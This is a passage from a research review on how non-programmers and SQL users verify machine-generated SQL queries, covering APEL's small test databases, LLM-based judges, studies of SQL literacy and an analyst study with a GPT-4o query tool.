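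*SQLucid* comes close to reporting how many errors went unnoticed. It sorts the recorded tasks into three groups. In 48% of tasks, the first query was correct and the participant left it alone. In 47%, the first query was wrong and took an average of 1.8 edits to fix. In the other 5%, the participant rephrased the question or skipped the task. No group covers wrong first queries that participants accepted without editing, although 15% of the finished tasks ended with a wrong query. Sorting the recordings again by whether the participant tried to change the query would show how many errors were missed.

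## Judging results on small test databases

People who can't read SQL can still check a query if they can work out the right answer themselves. A real database usually has too many rows for that, but a made-up one with eight rows may be small enough. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system based on this idea. APEL shows the judge a question, a tiny database and the different results that several candidate queries return on it. The judge picks the right result without seeing any SQL, and APEL uses that choice to infer which query is correct.

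Producing training data for Text-to-SQL models normally requires people who know SQL, and the researchers wanted a cheaper way. The same method could in principle help an ordinary user choose between candidate queries.

### Finding a database on which the candidates disagree

One question in the study asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then keeps the names that appear on both lists. Another looks for individual students who own both. Even an expert could miss the difference in the SQL, but two rows are enough to expose it:

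| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |

The first query returns "Alice" and the second returns nothing. It is easy to see that neither student owns both animals, so the first query is wrong.

APEL finds and uses such databases in five steps:

1. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, writes 4,000 queries for the question, and APEL discards those that don't run.
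2. APEL treats queries as equivalent if they return the same results on 1,000 random databases. It keeps the 16 most common groups as candidates, and each one's share of the sample becomes its starting probability.
3. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one whose results should reveal most about which candidate is correct. It then deletes rows, about 5% at a time, while trying to keep the database informative. At most 30 rows may remain.
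4. The judge sees the question, the database and up to six different results, and picks one result or "none of the above".
5. APEL updates the probabilities. It asks the same person up to three questions, but stops early if one candidate passes 90%.

Random data can confuse people, for example by putting the United States in Asia. APEL therefore copies its values from the real database, sometimes with small changes. It also tries to avoid databases that make part of the question pointless, such as one where a section has only one member when the question is about the youngest person in that section.

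### Updating the probabilities

APEL does not eliminate a candidate when a judge picks a different result, because judges make mistakes. It uses Bayes' rule to lower the candidate's probability instead. If *s* is a candidate and *r* is the judge's answer, the new probability is:

*p*(*s* | *r*) = *p*(*s*) × *p*(*r* | *s*) ÷ Σ *p*(*s′*) × *p*(*r* | *s′*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of candidate *s* before the answer, and *p*(*r* | *s*) is the chance that the judge would give answer *r* if *s* were correct. The sum runs over all the candidates and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. During the study, APEL calculated *p*(*r* | *s*) as if a judge answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random.

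Suppose the candidates are the two queries for the shop's March question, with starting probabilities of 0.6 for counting rows and 0.4 for counting distinct customers. They return 3 and 2 on the shop's data, so the judge has three options: 3, 2 or "none of the above". The judge picks 2. If counting distinct customers is correct, the chance of this answer is 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.8. If counting rows is correct, the judge would pick 2 only at random, with a chance of 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1.

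| Candidate | Result | Probability before | Chance of the answer "2" | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts rows | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 ÷ 0.38 = 0.16 |
| Counts distinct customers | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 ÷ 0.38 = 0.84 |

The second candidate is now well ahead, but its probability is still below 0.9, so APEL would ask another question. If that question also had three options, an answer favouring the same candidate would raise its probability to 0.98, while an answer favouring the other candidate would lower it back to 0.4.

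The formula also lets APEL estimate how useful a question will be before asking it. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which candidate is correct, and it starts at 0.97 bits here. It would fall to an average of 0.54 bits across the three possible answers, an expected gain of 0.43 bits. A question using a database in which nobody ordered twice would have an expected gain of zero, because both queries would return the same number.

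### What the students achieved

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. After watching a 12-minute video, the students worked through 240 questions from Spider's development set in batches of 30. They earned $15 per batch, plus a bonus of $5 if more than 85% of the answers agreed with the researchers' own, or $10 if more than 95% did. A batch took one to two hours, or two to four minutes per question.

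On average, 2.5 students judged each question, and each student saw 1.84 test databases per question. Each database had about eight records. The students chose the right option 72% of the time. Guessing would have been right at most a third of the time, since a useful test database produces at least two different results and "none of the above" is always an option.

To combine the answers, the researchers replaced the assumed 0.7 with error rates that they estimated for each student and each database. They estimated these rates without knowing the right answers, from how often students agreed with one another and with Codex. APEL's final choice was then correct for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The original Spider queries were also correct for 75%. Zhong and colleagues call the people who wrote those queries experts, but *Automated Validating and Fixing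 of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, reports that most were undergraduates.

| Share of questions with a correct query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| APEL with one student per question | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| APEL with all the students' answers | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
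| Original Spider query | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| At least one candidate correct | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students helped most on hard questions, where accuracy rose by 30 points. On easy questions, relying on one student lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%. That version of APEL eliminated every candidate that didn't match the student's answers, so one mistake could remove a correct query. Combining several people's answers and allowing for mistakes reversed the loss.

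With 240 questions, each overall score has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so the students and the original annotators may differ somewhat in accuracy despite their identical scores.

Some of the students' mistakes had little to do with databases. One question required them to add 170,115 and 50,456. APEL could not avoid hard arithmetic like this because it measures the effort of a question only by the number of rows. Another question asked how many friends Kyle has, when the database contained two students called Kyle. Some students found the work boring and said they would not want to do it again.

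### The errors in the original queries

To build a reliable answer key for scoring the students, two of the researchers answered all 240 questions with APEL and settled their disagreements by discussion. When their agreed answer differed from the result of Spider's gold query, they corrected the query if they thought their answer was strictly better. They corrected 61 of the 240 queries (25%), close to the 27% of the development set that Zhou and colleagues estimate to be faulty. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

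Many of the faults are silent errors that a single well-chosen row can expose:

| Question | Fault in the gold query | A row that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| How many countries have a republic as their form of government? | It accepts only the exact text "Republic" | A country listed as "Federal Republic" |
| How many concerts has each singer given? | An inner join drops singers without concerts | A singer with no concerts |
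| Who is the youngest person? | `LIMIT 1` returns only one name | A second person of the same age |

Another question, "Which recording company was founded the earliest?", had no correct query. The database gives the founding year of each orchestra, not of its recording company, and the gold query returned the company of the oldest orchestra. One APEL user pointed this out in a comment, but neither Spider nor APEL had a way to mark a question as unanswerable.

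Some of these faults came from deliberate choices. According to Zhong and colleagues, Spider's creators preferred short, plausible queries because such queries were easier for the models of the time to learn.

### What the method needs and what it leaves untested

APEL can succeed only if one of its candidate queries is correct. No candidate was correct for 12% of all the questions and 31% of the extra hard ones, but APEL always returns its most probable candidate. Choosing "none of the above" doesn't stop it from returning a wrong query. If the screen shows every candidate's result, that answer is equally likely whichever candidate is correct, so the candidates' probabilities stay the same.

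Codex also had the advantage of prompts that included solved questions about the same database, which a new database would not have. Missing candidates remained a problem with GPT-4o, a later model. *PleaSQLarify* drew about 50 candidates per question from it, but 7 of the 12 users could not find the interpretation they had in mind for at least one task.

Using APEL to create the answer key may have favoured the students. If no test database exposed an error, the researchers could easily have missed it, and APEL would have received credit for a query with the same error. But the researchers kept the original query whenever a question was ambiguous, which favoured the original annotators.

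The students could compare several options, like the crowd workers in Berant and colleagues' experiment, so the 72% is also not a detection rate. A person who sees only "Alice" has to judge it without the empty result for comparison. They could still work out the answer from two rows, but Zhong and colleagues did not test how often people accept a wrong result shown alone. Nor do Zhong and colleagues report how often students rejected the correct query's result, which would be the closest measure to a false-rejection rate.

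Preparing test databases for all 240 questions took about 100 hours of processor time. Finding a single database could take several minutes, which is much too slow for a person waiting for an answer.

### Language models in place of the students

Recent systems still use small databases, but a language model judges the results instead of a person. In 2025, Yang and colleagues presented SQLDriller, which looks for wrong gold queries in training data. It generates ten varied candidate queries with a language model and uses equivalence-checking software to find small databases on which their results differ. In a separate call, a model answers the original question directly from the rows, and SQLDriller selects the candidate whose results match those answers most often.

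In a separate test, the model answered up to 91.0% of Spider questions and 83.2% of BIRD questions correctly from such rows. This makes it plausible that the model is a better judge than the students, but does not prove it, because the students' 72% came from different questions and databases.

Unrealistic values in the data also led the model to make mistakes. When asked for the average age of some dogs, it left out one whose age was listed as 2,147,483,648, although the SQL correctly included it. Yang and colleagues now limit such values to a realistic range.

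*DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a database on which the two most common candidate queries give different results, then write a Python program to answer the question on that database. It chooses the query whose result is closer to the program's. On 500 BIRD questions, this method was 53.4% accurate with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 51.2% for choosing the most common result. With GPT-5 it was 51.2% accurate, compared with 50.4% for the best other method. There was little room to improve, since the five candidates included a correct one for fewer than 60% of the questions.

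Most of these databases contain invented rows, which can make a wrong query look right. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (Kikot, Shulgin and Xu, 2026) describes two queries that differ only in whether they search for "East Bohemia" or "east Bohemia". The real database uses the second spelling, so an invented row with the first spelling would make the wrong query look right.

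Their method therefore takes a few rows from the real database that contributed to the two queries' results. But it works only if the queries return different results on the real data. For example, it could not expose a missing `DISTINCT` in a query about a month without repeat customers, but an invented database could.

Even a tiny database can be misread. In one example from Kikot and colleagues, two women have loans but only one has a credit card. Asked which women have a loan and a credit card, a small Qwen model wrongly named both in 23% or 35% of attempts, depending on the format of the tables. They reduced the effect of such mistakes by asking three times and taking the majority answer.

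The synthetic-data checker by Alrashed and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary judgment of correctness, because it judges a single query without comparing it with others. A model invents a small database and the correct answer to the question on that database, and the checker rejects the query if its result differs. The researchers prefer invented rows because a random sample of real ones often contains nothing relevant to the question. Invented rows can also be made to include zeros, missing values and duplicates.

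Other successors ask the user what their question means instead of showing them test data. *ARCS* offers multiple-choice clarifications, and *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) chooses each clarifying question by its expected information gain, as APEL does. The answers can settle what the user wants, but this approach doesn't show the user how the final query handles a tie or a missing value.

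### Results and query text as evidence

A result shows what a query does on one set of data, while the SQL shows what it would do on any data, provided the reader can follow it. They reveal different errors:

| Evidence | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the real database | An implausible number, or an empty list caused by a misspelled filter value | Mishandled ties, duplicates or missing values that the current data don't contain |
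| Result on a small test database | Any error that one of its rows exposes | Errors that no row exposes; with invented rows, also wrong spellings or codes |
| Query text | A missing condition or wrong join, whatever the data contain | Wrong spellings or codes, and effects between steps that the reader fails to trace |

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a generated query that lacked a required `DISTINCT` but still returned the right result because the benchmark's database contained no duplicates.

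Zhong and colleagues measured how much real data hide by simulating a judge who always knows the right result. They gave this judge either Spider's original databases or APEL's small ones, for about 520 questions, and treated Spider's gold queries as correct:

| Share of questions with the correct query chosen | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 87% | 80% | 56% | 45% | 72% |
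| Perfect judge, original database | 98% | 90% | 83% | 66% | 86% |
| Perfect judge, up to three small databases | 93% | 95% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| At least one candidate correct | 98% | 96% | 98% | 81% | 94% |

With the original databases, the perfect judge scored 8 points below the maximum. In the cases it missed, there was a correct candidate, but a wrong one that Codex preferred returned the same result. The gap was largest for hard questions, at 15 points.

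On easy questions, judgments were more accurate with the original databases than with small ones. Overall accuracy was also lower when the judge saw only one small database per question (81%) than with the original databases (86%). A large database may distinguish between many candidate queries at once.

But the original databases held 33,295 records on average (a few very large ones probably raise the average a lot), while the small ones held 10 in total across all the rounds for a question. No person could work out the right result from 33,295 records, so the 86% applies to someone who already knows the right answer. It doesn't apply to the non-programmers in Rai and colleagues' experiment, who had to guess whether a result was plausible.

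No study seems to have randomly assigned people to judge the same queries from either their results or their SQL. The detection rates of 48% for results and 36% for whole queries come from separate studies with different people, questions and models. The 72% from APEL is for a different task.

In the *PleaSQLarify* study, 12 participants who knew some SQL could narrow down the candidate queries either by choosing clauses or by comparing results on databases with fewer than ten rows per table. They compared results more often as the queries grew more complex. One participant chose clauses in the early tasks but relied increasingly on results once the clauses became too hard to interpret. These choices suggest that people find results more convenient for complex queries, but they don't show which method led to fewer mistakes.

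Kikot and colleagues mention RATEST, a teaching system from Duke University that shows students a small database on which their query gives the wrong result, without revealing the correct query. *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022) tested how many query errors people found with the help of example databases. It compared ordinary examples with more abstract ones that use variables, and all 64 participants said they would like to see such examples when learning SQL. The final study left out its baseline condition, so we don't know how many more errors the examples helped people find.

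## How SQL literacy changes the verdicts

Someone who can read SQL has all the evidence a non-programmer has, plus the query itself, so they should catch more errors. Existing studies can't confirm this. Those that sorted participants by skill included few experts and counted how many tasks or repairs people finished. Nobody seems to have tested people's SQL skill and asked those at different levels to accept or reject the same queries.

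### Skill groups within one study

The most detailed figures come from the comparison of SQLucid with DIY and MISP. Of the 30 participants, 15 had never used SQL, ten knew the basics but had to look up the syntax, and five wrote it fluently. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each group completed correctly, on average:

| Participants | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used SQL (15) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
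| Knew the basics (10) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Fluent (5) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Lead of the fluent over those who never used SQL | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tool mattered far more than the skill. People who had never used SQL did better with SQLucid than fluent users did with DIY.

The results in *SQLucid* give no sign that its tool removed a gap between skill groups that the other two tools left open. The paper concludes that the tool helps close the gap, because the groups' scores with it did not differ significantly (p = 0.88). But the published averages and standard deviations imply that the scores did not differ significantly with the other tools either (p is about 0.7 for DIY and 0.26 for MISP). Fluent users led by half a task with both SQLucid and DIY.

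With only five fluent users, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% interval for their lead with SQLucid runs from about 0.6 tasks behind to 1.6 tasks ahead. The true lead would have to be about 1.5 tasks out of eight for a comparison of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The STEPS study had even fewer experts, with four participants who were fluent in SQL, ten who knew the basics and ten who had never used it. Tian and colleagues report that the three groups performed similarly with each tool, and infer that expertise does not significantly affect how well people do with STEPS.

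Neither study gave users fluent in SQL much chance to use their skill. Participants in the STEPS study could look at the SQL but not edit it, so an expert who spotted a mistake still had to repair it through the tool. SQLucid shows the SQL only if the user clicks a button, which the researchers added because pilot users who knew SQL wanted to double-check the code. So the scores mostly reflect how well people work with English explanations, which they can read without knowing SQL. Experts might still be better at noticing errors, but the scores don't separate noticing an error from repairing it.

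Skill should have counted for more in the study where 26 people repaired wrong queries, because they could edit the SQL by hand. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, an extended account of that study, describe three groups. Nine novices had never used SQL or did not know its syntax. Ten intermediate users had taken an introductory course or understood the syntax, and seven experienced users knew SQL well or had worked with it a lot. The paper breaks down accuracy by aid, type of error and difficulty, but not by skill. It does show how often each group used an aid when one was available:

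| Participants | DIY | SQLVis diagram | MISP dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (9) | 86% | 88% | 38% |
| Intermediate (10) | 84% | 90% | 44% |
| Experienced (7) | 53% | 43% | 41% |

Experienced users often skipped DIY and the diagram because they thought they could find the mistake faster without them. One called DIY's step-by-step execution redundant, since "most errors can be found at first glance". That may be true of obvious errors, but every query in the study was wrong, so anyone who suspected a mistake at first glance was bound to be right that there was one.

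These habits also skewed the unaided group, which included attempts where the participant ignored an aid. Assuming everyone attempted the same number of queries, experienced users made about a third of the unaided attempts, but only 19% of those with DIY and 15% of those with the diagram. If experienced users were also better at repairing queries, they would have raised the unaided score and made the aids look less helpful than they were.

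### How researchers measure literacy

Most studies measure SQL literacy by asking participants about their experience. *PleaSQLarify* classed nine of its 12 participants as intermediate because they reported some exposure to writing and interpreting queries, and three as advanced because they reported doing so regularly. Other researchers rely on courses or work history. Zhang and colleagues invited students who had taken a database course. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) recruited 20 freelancers who had worked as analysts with SQL skills and who also reported at least basic familiarity with the language.

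The studies use different labels for the same level of SQL skill. Someone who has taken an introductory course but still looks up syntax is "intermediate" in the study by Ning and colleagues and a "novice" in the one by Tian and colleagues. Needing to look up syntax is also a poor guide to how well someone can judge a query, since a person can forget how to write a join and still recognise a wrong one.

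People who work with data do not necessarily know much SQL. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes 12 Adobe employees with master's degrees or doctorates whose work related directly or indirectly to querying databases. Six rated their SQL as beginner or basic, four as intermediate and two as advanced.

Koops (2022), in *Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested people instead. The 242 participants included 209 from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, 21 recruited through academic contacts and social media, and 12 employees of the bank ING. Koops asked the 85 who said they knew SQL to write five queries, arranged roughly from easy to hard:

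| Queries written correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, of the 85 tested | 15 | 39 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Of the people who claimed to know SQL, 70 (82%) wrote at least one correct query, and Koops classed them as proficient. Only 31 (36%) wrote two or more correct queries, and only 12 (14%) wrote three or more. If researchers accept "I know SQL" as proof of literacy, their study may therefore include many people who can handle only the simplest queries.

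The participants also rated their own skill on a five-point scale. Those who passed gave themselves 2.7 on average, and those who failed 1.9. Koops suggests that self-ratings alone might have been enough. But the ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.8, as large as the gap between the groups, so sorting individuals by their ratings would put many of them in the wrong group. People may also judge themselves by different standards. Someone who writes simple reports every day may feel fluent without ever having met a correlated subquery.

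The test has weaknesses. People who said they didn't know SQL did not take it, so it could not identify those who underrated themselves. The automatic scoring could reject a query for a typo or an unfamiliar SQL dialect. Those who passed spent an average of 37 minutes on the whole survey, so some may have left the later queries blank because they were tired.

A writing test also measures a different skill from the one a judge needs. Koops showed the 85 people a one-line query that looks up the airline with the abbreviation UAL, and asked what it would return. Nine of the 15 who had failed the writing test answered correctly, as did 57 of the 70 who had passed. Most of the other answers were imprecise rather than wrong. Some people can evidently read simple SQL that they cannot write, and a person who can write a short query may still misunderstand a long one that somebody else wrote.

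### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Koops also ran a judging experiment, but only with people who said they did not know SQL. The 303 participants whose responses Koops kept each judged seven answers about a database of dog kennels, after one practice question. They saw the question, the system's answer and the tables, and had to write "yes" or "no" and give a reason. The tables had at most 20 rows each, so participants could often work out the right answer by hand, unlike Rai and colleagues' students. About half of the system's answers were wrong.

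Participants gave the right "yes" or "no" verdict 70% of the time, but they gave both the right verdict and a valid reason only 35% of the time. One person accepted an average, saying "I would assume the computer knows how to calculate averages". Another rejected an answer because a phone number in it looked odd, although the number had nothing to do with the error.

The 35% is a harsh measure of how well people judged, because it requires a valid reason as well as a right verdict. Participants without an aid gave both for about half of the wrong answers, but for only a quarter of the correct ones. Koops suggests that it is easier to explain why something is wrong than why it is right. A user who accepts a correct answer for a poor reason still has a correct answer, though the same reasoning may lead them to a wrong verdict next time.

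Some errors were much easier to explain than others:

| Error in the answer | Right verdict and valid reason, without an aid |
|---|---|
| A column is missing | 70% |
| The wrong column appears | 57% |
| The query left out a filter | 50% |
| An extra column appears | 9% |

The last figure may be a poor measure of people's ability, because an answer with an extra column still contains everything the user asked for. Koops showed half of the participants colours that linked words in the question to columns in the tables, but the overall scores were nearly the same (35% with colours and 36% without).

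Koops excluded people who knew SQL, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done. Part of their advantage might be knowing why a query is wrong, as Zhang and colleagues' students usually did when they rejected one. Someone who can name the defect is better placed to get it fixed, but a score based only on accepting and rejecting queries wouldn't measure that ability.

### What trained people still miss

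Training does not prevent silent errors. The many faulty gold queries in Spider and BIRD came from people who knew SQL.

Teaching assistants make similar mistakes when they grade students. *Data Generation for Testing and Grading SQL Queries* (2014) examined answers to 14 SQL assignments in an undergraduate course at IIT Bombay. On two of the assignments, the assistants marked some students' queries correct even though they joined the wrong tables. The queries had returned the right result on the test data the assistants had created.

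People also find it hard to judge queries they have written themselves. Casterella and Vijayasarathy (2013), in *An Experimental Investigation of Complexity in Database Query Formulation Tasks*, found that students became worse at evaluating the accuracy of their own queries as the queries grew more complex. Clear wording of the request also mattered more on complex tasks. In another laboratory experiment, *The Effects of Task Complexity and Time Availability Limitations on Human Performance*, task complexity was the main influence on people's confidence. People probably notice that a complex query is difficult, but they can't tell from the difficulty alone whether the query is wrong.

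These findings may not carry over fully to queries written by a model. People who misread a question will probably misread it again when checking their own query, but someone checking a model's query may notice that the model misread the question. On the other hand, that person has to work out what each part of the query is for, which they would already know if they had written it.

Classroom exercises with generated SQL could provide better evidence, but they often have other aims. In one database course, 166 engineering students invented questions meant to make ChatGPT write wrong SQL, then compared its queries with their own solutions. The exercise gives students practice in criticising a model's output, but it cannot show how often they would ordinarily detect wrong SQL, because they chose questions they expected the model to get wrong and had their own answers to compare with.

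### Why 36% against 48% does not mean that skill hurts

Taken alone, the detection rates of Rai and colleagues' non-programmers (48%) and Zhang and colleagues' readers of whole queries (36%) suggest that people judge better without SQL. But almost everything else about the two experiments differed too:

| | Non-programmers | SQL readers with whole queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30, mostly simple | 2, both long |
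| Evidence | The answer, sample rows and an explanation | The schema and the SQL |
| Share of verdicts on correct candidates | 57% | 35% (6 of 17) |
| Typical time per verdict | 24 seconds (average) | 8.8 minutes (median) |
| Errors caught | 48% | 36% (4 of 11) |
| Correct candidates rejected | 30% | 0% (0 of 6) |
| Balanced accuracy | 59% | 68% |

The non-programmers rejected far more of both the correct and incorrect queries, which raises the detection rate even if the rejections are random. The SQL readers had higher balanced accuracy.

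The SQL readers' lead is no more reliable than the non-programmers' lead in detection, since both depend on the SQL readers' 17 verdicts. If the SQL readers' actual false-rejection rate were at the top of its 95% interval, their balanced accuracy would be only about 45%. Even if both experiments had been much larger, they would still have differed in question length and in whether people judged results or code.

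### An experiment that would isolate literacy

In a fair comparison, everyone would judge the same candidate queries, some correct and some wrong, with the same time and instructions. Participants would first take a reading test, which could ask them to write down the result of a short query on a few rows, or to say which of two queries answers a question. The researchers could then use each person's score instead of dividing people into novices and experts.

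They should also randomly assign half of the participants to see only the question and the result, and the other half to see the SQL as well. If literacy helps because people can read the query, better SQL readers should have a larger advantage when the SQL is visible. If their advantage is just as large without it, they may be more careful, better with numbers or more familiar with the subject.

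Suppose weaker readers catch 40% of errors and stronger readers catch 60%. If each person judges ten wrong queries, and any two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, a study would need roughly 18 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing whether a 20-point advantage appears only when the SQL is visible would take about 36 people in each of four groups. Everyone would also have to judge a similar number of correct queries, to show whether stronger readers catch more errors only because they reject more queries overall.

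Even this design would compare people who had chosen to learn SQL with people who had not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. To measure the effect of the skill itself, researchers could recruit people who do not know SQL and teach it to a randomly chosen half. The others would take a course of the same length on something else, such as spreadsheets. Both groups would judge the same queries, after which the second group could learn SQL too. With a short course, the experiment would measure what basic literacy adds, but not what an analyst gains from years of work with one company's data.

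## Analysts and developers checking SQL while they work

At work, an analyst accepts a generated query by running it and reporting the result, and a developer accepts one by putting it into a program. Analysts are rarely asked to judge whether a query is correct. People who just want to finish a task may check less carefully than the students in Zhang and colleagues' study, who were asked to make that judgment. In the study closest to this situation, people who got their SQL from GPT-4o worked faster than people who wrote it by hand, but fewer of their answers were correct.

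### Getting SQL from a model or writing it by hand

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, by Panos Ipeirotis and Haotian Zheng of New York University, reports a study of 20 professionals and graduate students recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Fourteen had intermediate SQL skills and six had advanced skills. Ten, chosen at random, used a query tool that the paper calls SQL-LLM. The other ten wrote SQL by hand in Snowflake, a commercial database platform that had no similar tool in its web interface at the time. Both groups worked remotely on the same 12 BIRD questions, about books, countries and US legislators, and queried the same data on the same servers.

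People with the tool typed a question in ordinary language. The tool sent it to GPT-4o with the schema and five to ten worked examples, then showed the SQL in an editor, where the user could read it, change it, run it or ask again. The tool held back any query that failed its check against the schema, so the mistakes that reached users were unlikely to cause error messages.

| | GPT-4o tool | SQL by hand |
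|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 |
| Average time per question | 7.0 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Right answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Right answers per hour | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The counts and hourly rates are calculated from the published percentages and times. Ipeirotis and Zheng estimate that the time saved was 31%. The plain averages differ by 34%, but a few very slow attempts by hand may have inflated that difference. Even the time saving is only borderline statistically significant, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.07 depending on the analysis.

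The 18-point gap in accuracy is uncertain too. An analysis by participant, which accounts for the correlation among each person's 12 answers, gives p = 0.08 and a 95% interval from 39 points worse with the tool to 2 points better. The tool may have made answers far less accurate, and it is unlikely to have made them much more accurate.

### Wrong answers that looked right

Of the tool users' 65 wrong submissions, 34 ran without errors and returned a plausible result. If all 55 correct submissions also returned plausible results, 38% of the submissions with plausible results were wrong.

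One question asked, "How many authors are named Adam?" The gold query looks for names that begin with Adam:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE 'Adam%';
```

The query with `'Adam%'` returns 21. In SQL, the percent sign stands for any text, so adding another one in front (`'%Adam%'`) finds "Adam" anywhere in the name. That query also counts people whose surname is Adams and returns 39. Nobody knows offhand how many authors in a database are named Adam, so 39 doesn't look wrong, and the only clue to the error is the extra percent sign in the SQL.

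The gold query is debatable too, since it would count an author called Adamina. Participants also saw a hint that gave the condition as `author_name LIKE 'Adam'`, without a percent sign. Taken literally, the hint excludes Adam-Troy Castro, whom the gold query counts. Six people, five of whom were writing by hand, followed the hint literally and got no credit. Counting their answers as right would widen the gap to 47% against 68% (p = 0.050).

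In the sessions with usable audio, participants using the tool checked the SQL on nearly every task but still missed many wrong answers. The satisfaction participants expressed aloud was also a poor indicator of whether their final answer was right, with or without the tool.

This evidence is limited because only 11 of the 20 sessions had audio that the researchers could analyse, and only four of those were with tool users. Two analysts who coded the recordings separately agreed well on frustration and confusion but poorly on hesitation, so the recordings are weak evidence of how often people paused before accepting a query. They do suggest that the tool changed what people focused on. Those writing by hand explored the schema and struggled with syntax, while tool users mostly relied on the model to handle the schema, at least on easier questions, and compared its SQL with what they had meant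 to ask.

### Timeouts, hints and fixed pay

In one session, the tool kept timing out, and the published figures imply that the participant got only about one of the 12 questions right. Without this session, the accuracy gap shrinks from 18 to 14 points (p = 0.14).

The hints named the columns and operators to use, so participants had less to figure out than people usually do at work. Participants writing SQL by hand didn't have to search for the right column, and those using the tool had a condition to compare with the model's SQL. Either group could have benefited more, so Ipeirotis and Zheng cannot tell how the hints affected the comparison. On a real request with no hints, the model's SQL would depend on more guesses, and the user would have less to check them against.

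Everyone received $100 regardless of how many answers were right. The flat payment probably affected tool users more, because it is easier to submit a finished query that looks fine than half a query of your own. Some of the accuracy gap may come from the pay, but the study had no group with a bonus to test this.

The researchers checked the gold answers for all 12 questions and found that one belonged to a different question. Participants were asked which country's citizens have the lowest purchasing power, which the gold query equates with the highest inflation, but the grading looked for the country with the lowest inflation. Correcting this changed nine answers from wrong to right, seven of them by people writing by hand, and one from right to wrong, which widened the gap by 3 to 5 points.

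### Why 65 wrong submissions give no false-acceptance rate

It is tempting to read the tool users' 54% error rate as a false-acceptance rate. But Ipeirotis and Zheng did not record the first query that the model wrote for each question, only the one that the participant finally submitted. A wrong submission could be a model's mistake that the user missed, a mistake that the user noticed but failed to repair, or a correct query that the user spoiled. These two invented cases both end with 55 right answers:

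| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First queries right | 55 | 25 |
| First queries wrong | 65 | 95 |
| Wrong queries that users repaired | 0 | 32 |
| Right queries that users spoiled | 0 | 2 |
| Right answers submitted | 55 | 55 |

In the first case, users may have missed every error. In the second, they caught at least 32 of 95 (34%) and may have noticed others that they could not fix.

The model's first queries may also have been correct more often than the ones users submitted. In Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got at least 71% of BIRD questions right. If it did equally well here, users lost many correct answers by changing queries or because of the timeouts. But these 12 questions may have been harder than average, or participants may have typed them in ways that led the model to make mistakes. Rerunning the questions would not settle this, because the researchers can no longer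 tell which version of GPT-4o the tool used.

Ipeirotis and Zheng consider two explanations for the lower accuracy. Tool users may have checked queries about as well as anyone would, and the remaining errors may have come from something else, such as the timeouts. Or being given a finished query may have made users less likely to catch mistakes. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of what the model first wrote and what users did with it.

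### The first version reported the opposite result

The first version of the preprint, from November 2025, reported that the tool made people much more accurate. In December 2025 the researchers decided to redo every analysis from the raw data, and the current version, from November 2026, reverses that result:

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the tool | 75% | 46% |
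| Right answers by hand | 50% | 64% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Average time per question | 418 against 629 seconds | 418 against 629 seconds |
| Frustration | Lower with the tool | Similar |
| Workload and trust ratings | Better with the tool | Removed |
| Setting | Laboratory, PostgreSQL database | Remote, Snowflake database |

The researchers could not trace the old accuracy figures to any graded submissions. For the current version, they ran every submitted query and compared its result with the audited gold answer. They removed the workload and trust ratings because they had no questionnaire data and no reliable record that anyone had properly administered the questionnaire.

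The first version also contradicted itself. It gave an overall success rate of 33% on hard questions but rates of 75% and 50% for the two groups, and an overall rate cannot be lower than both. Its times for individual questions averaged 397 seconds with the tool and 646 by hand, but it reported overall averages of 418 and 629. In the current version, the individual times match the overall averages. Citations of this study for a gain in accuracy rely on numbers that its researchers have withdrawn. The data and code are now public, so other researchers can check the new accuracy result.

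The current result fits better with the comparison by Ning and colleagues, in which people repaired queries about as accurately by hand as with an aid. But those participants started with a wrong query, while people in the Snowflake group started with an empty editor.

### Repairing complex queries with ChatGPT

*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) looked more closely at what people do with a model's suggestions. Its 16 participants were six professionals, five graduate students and five undergraduates. Eight had used SQL for less than a year, four for one to six years, and four for more than six years.

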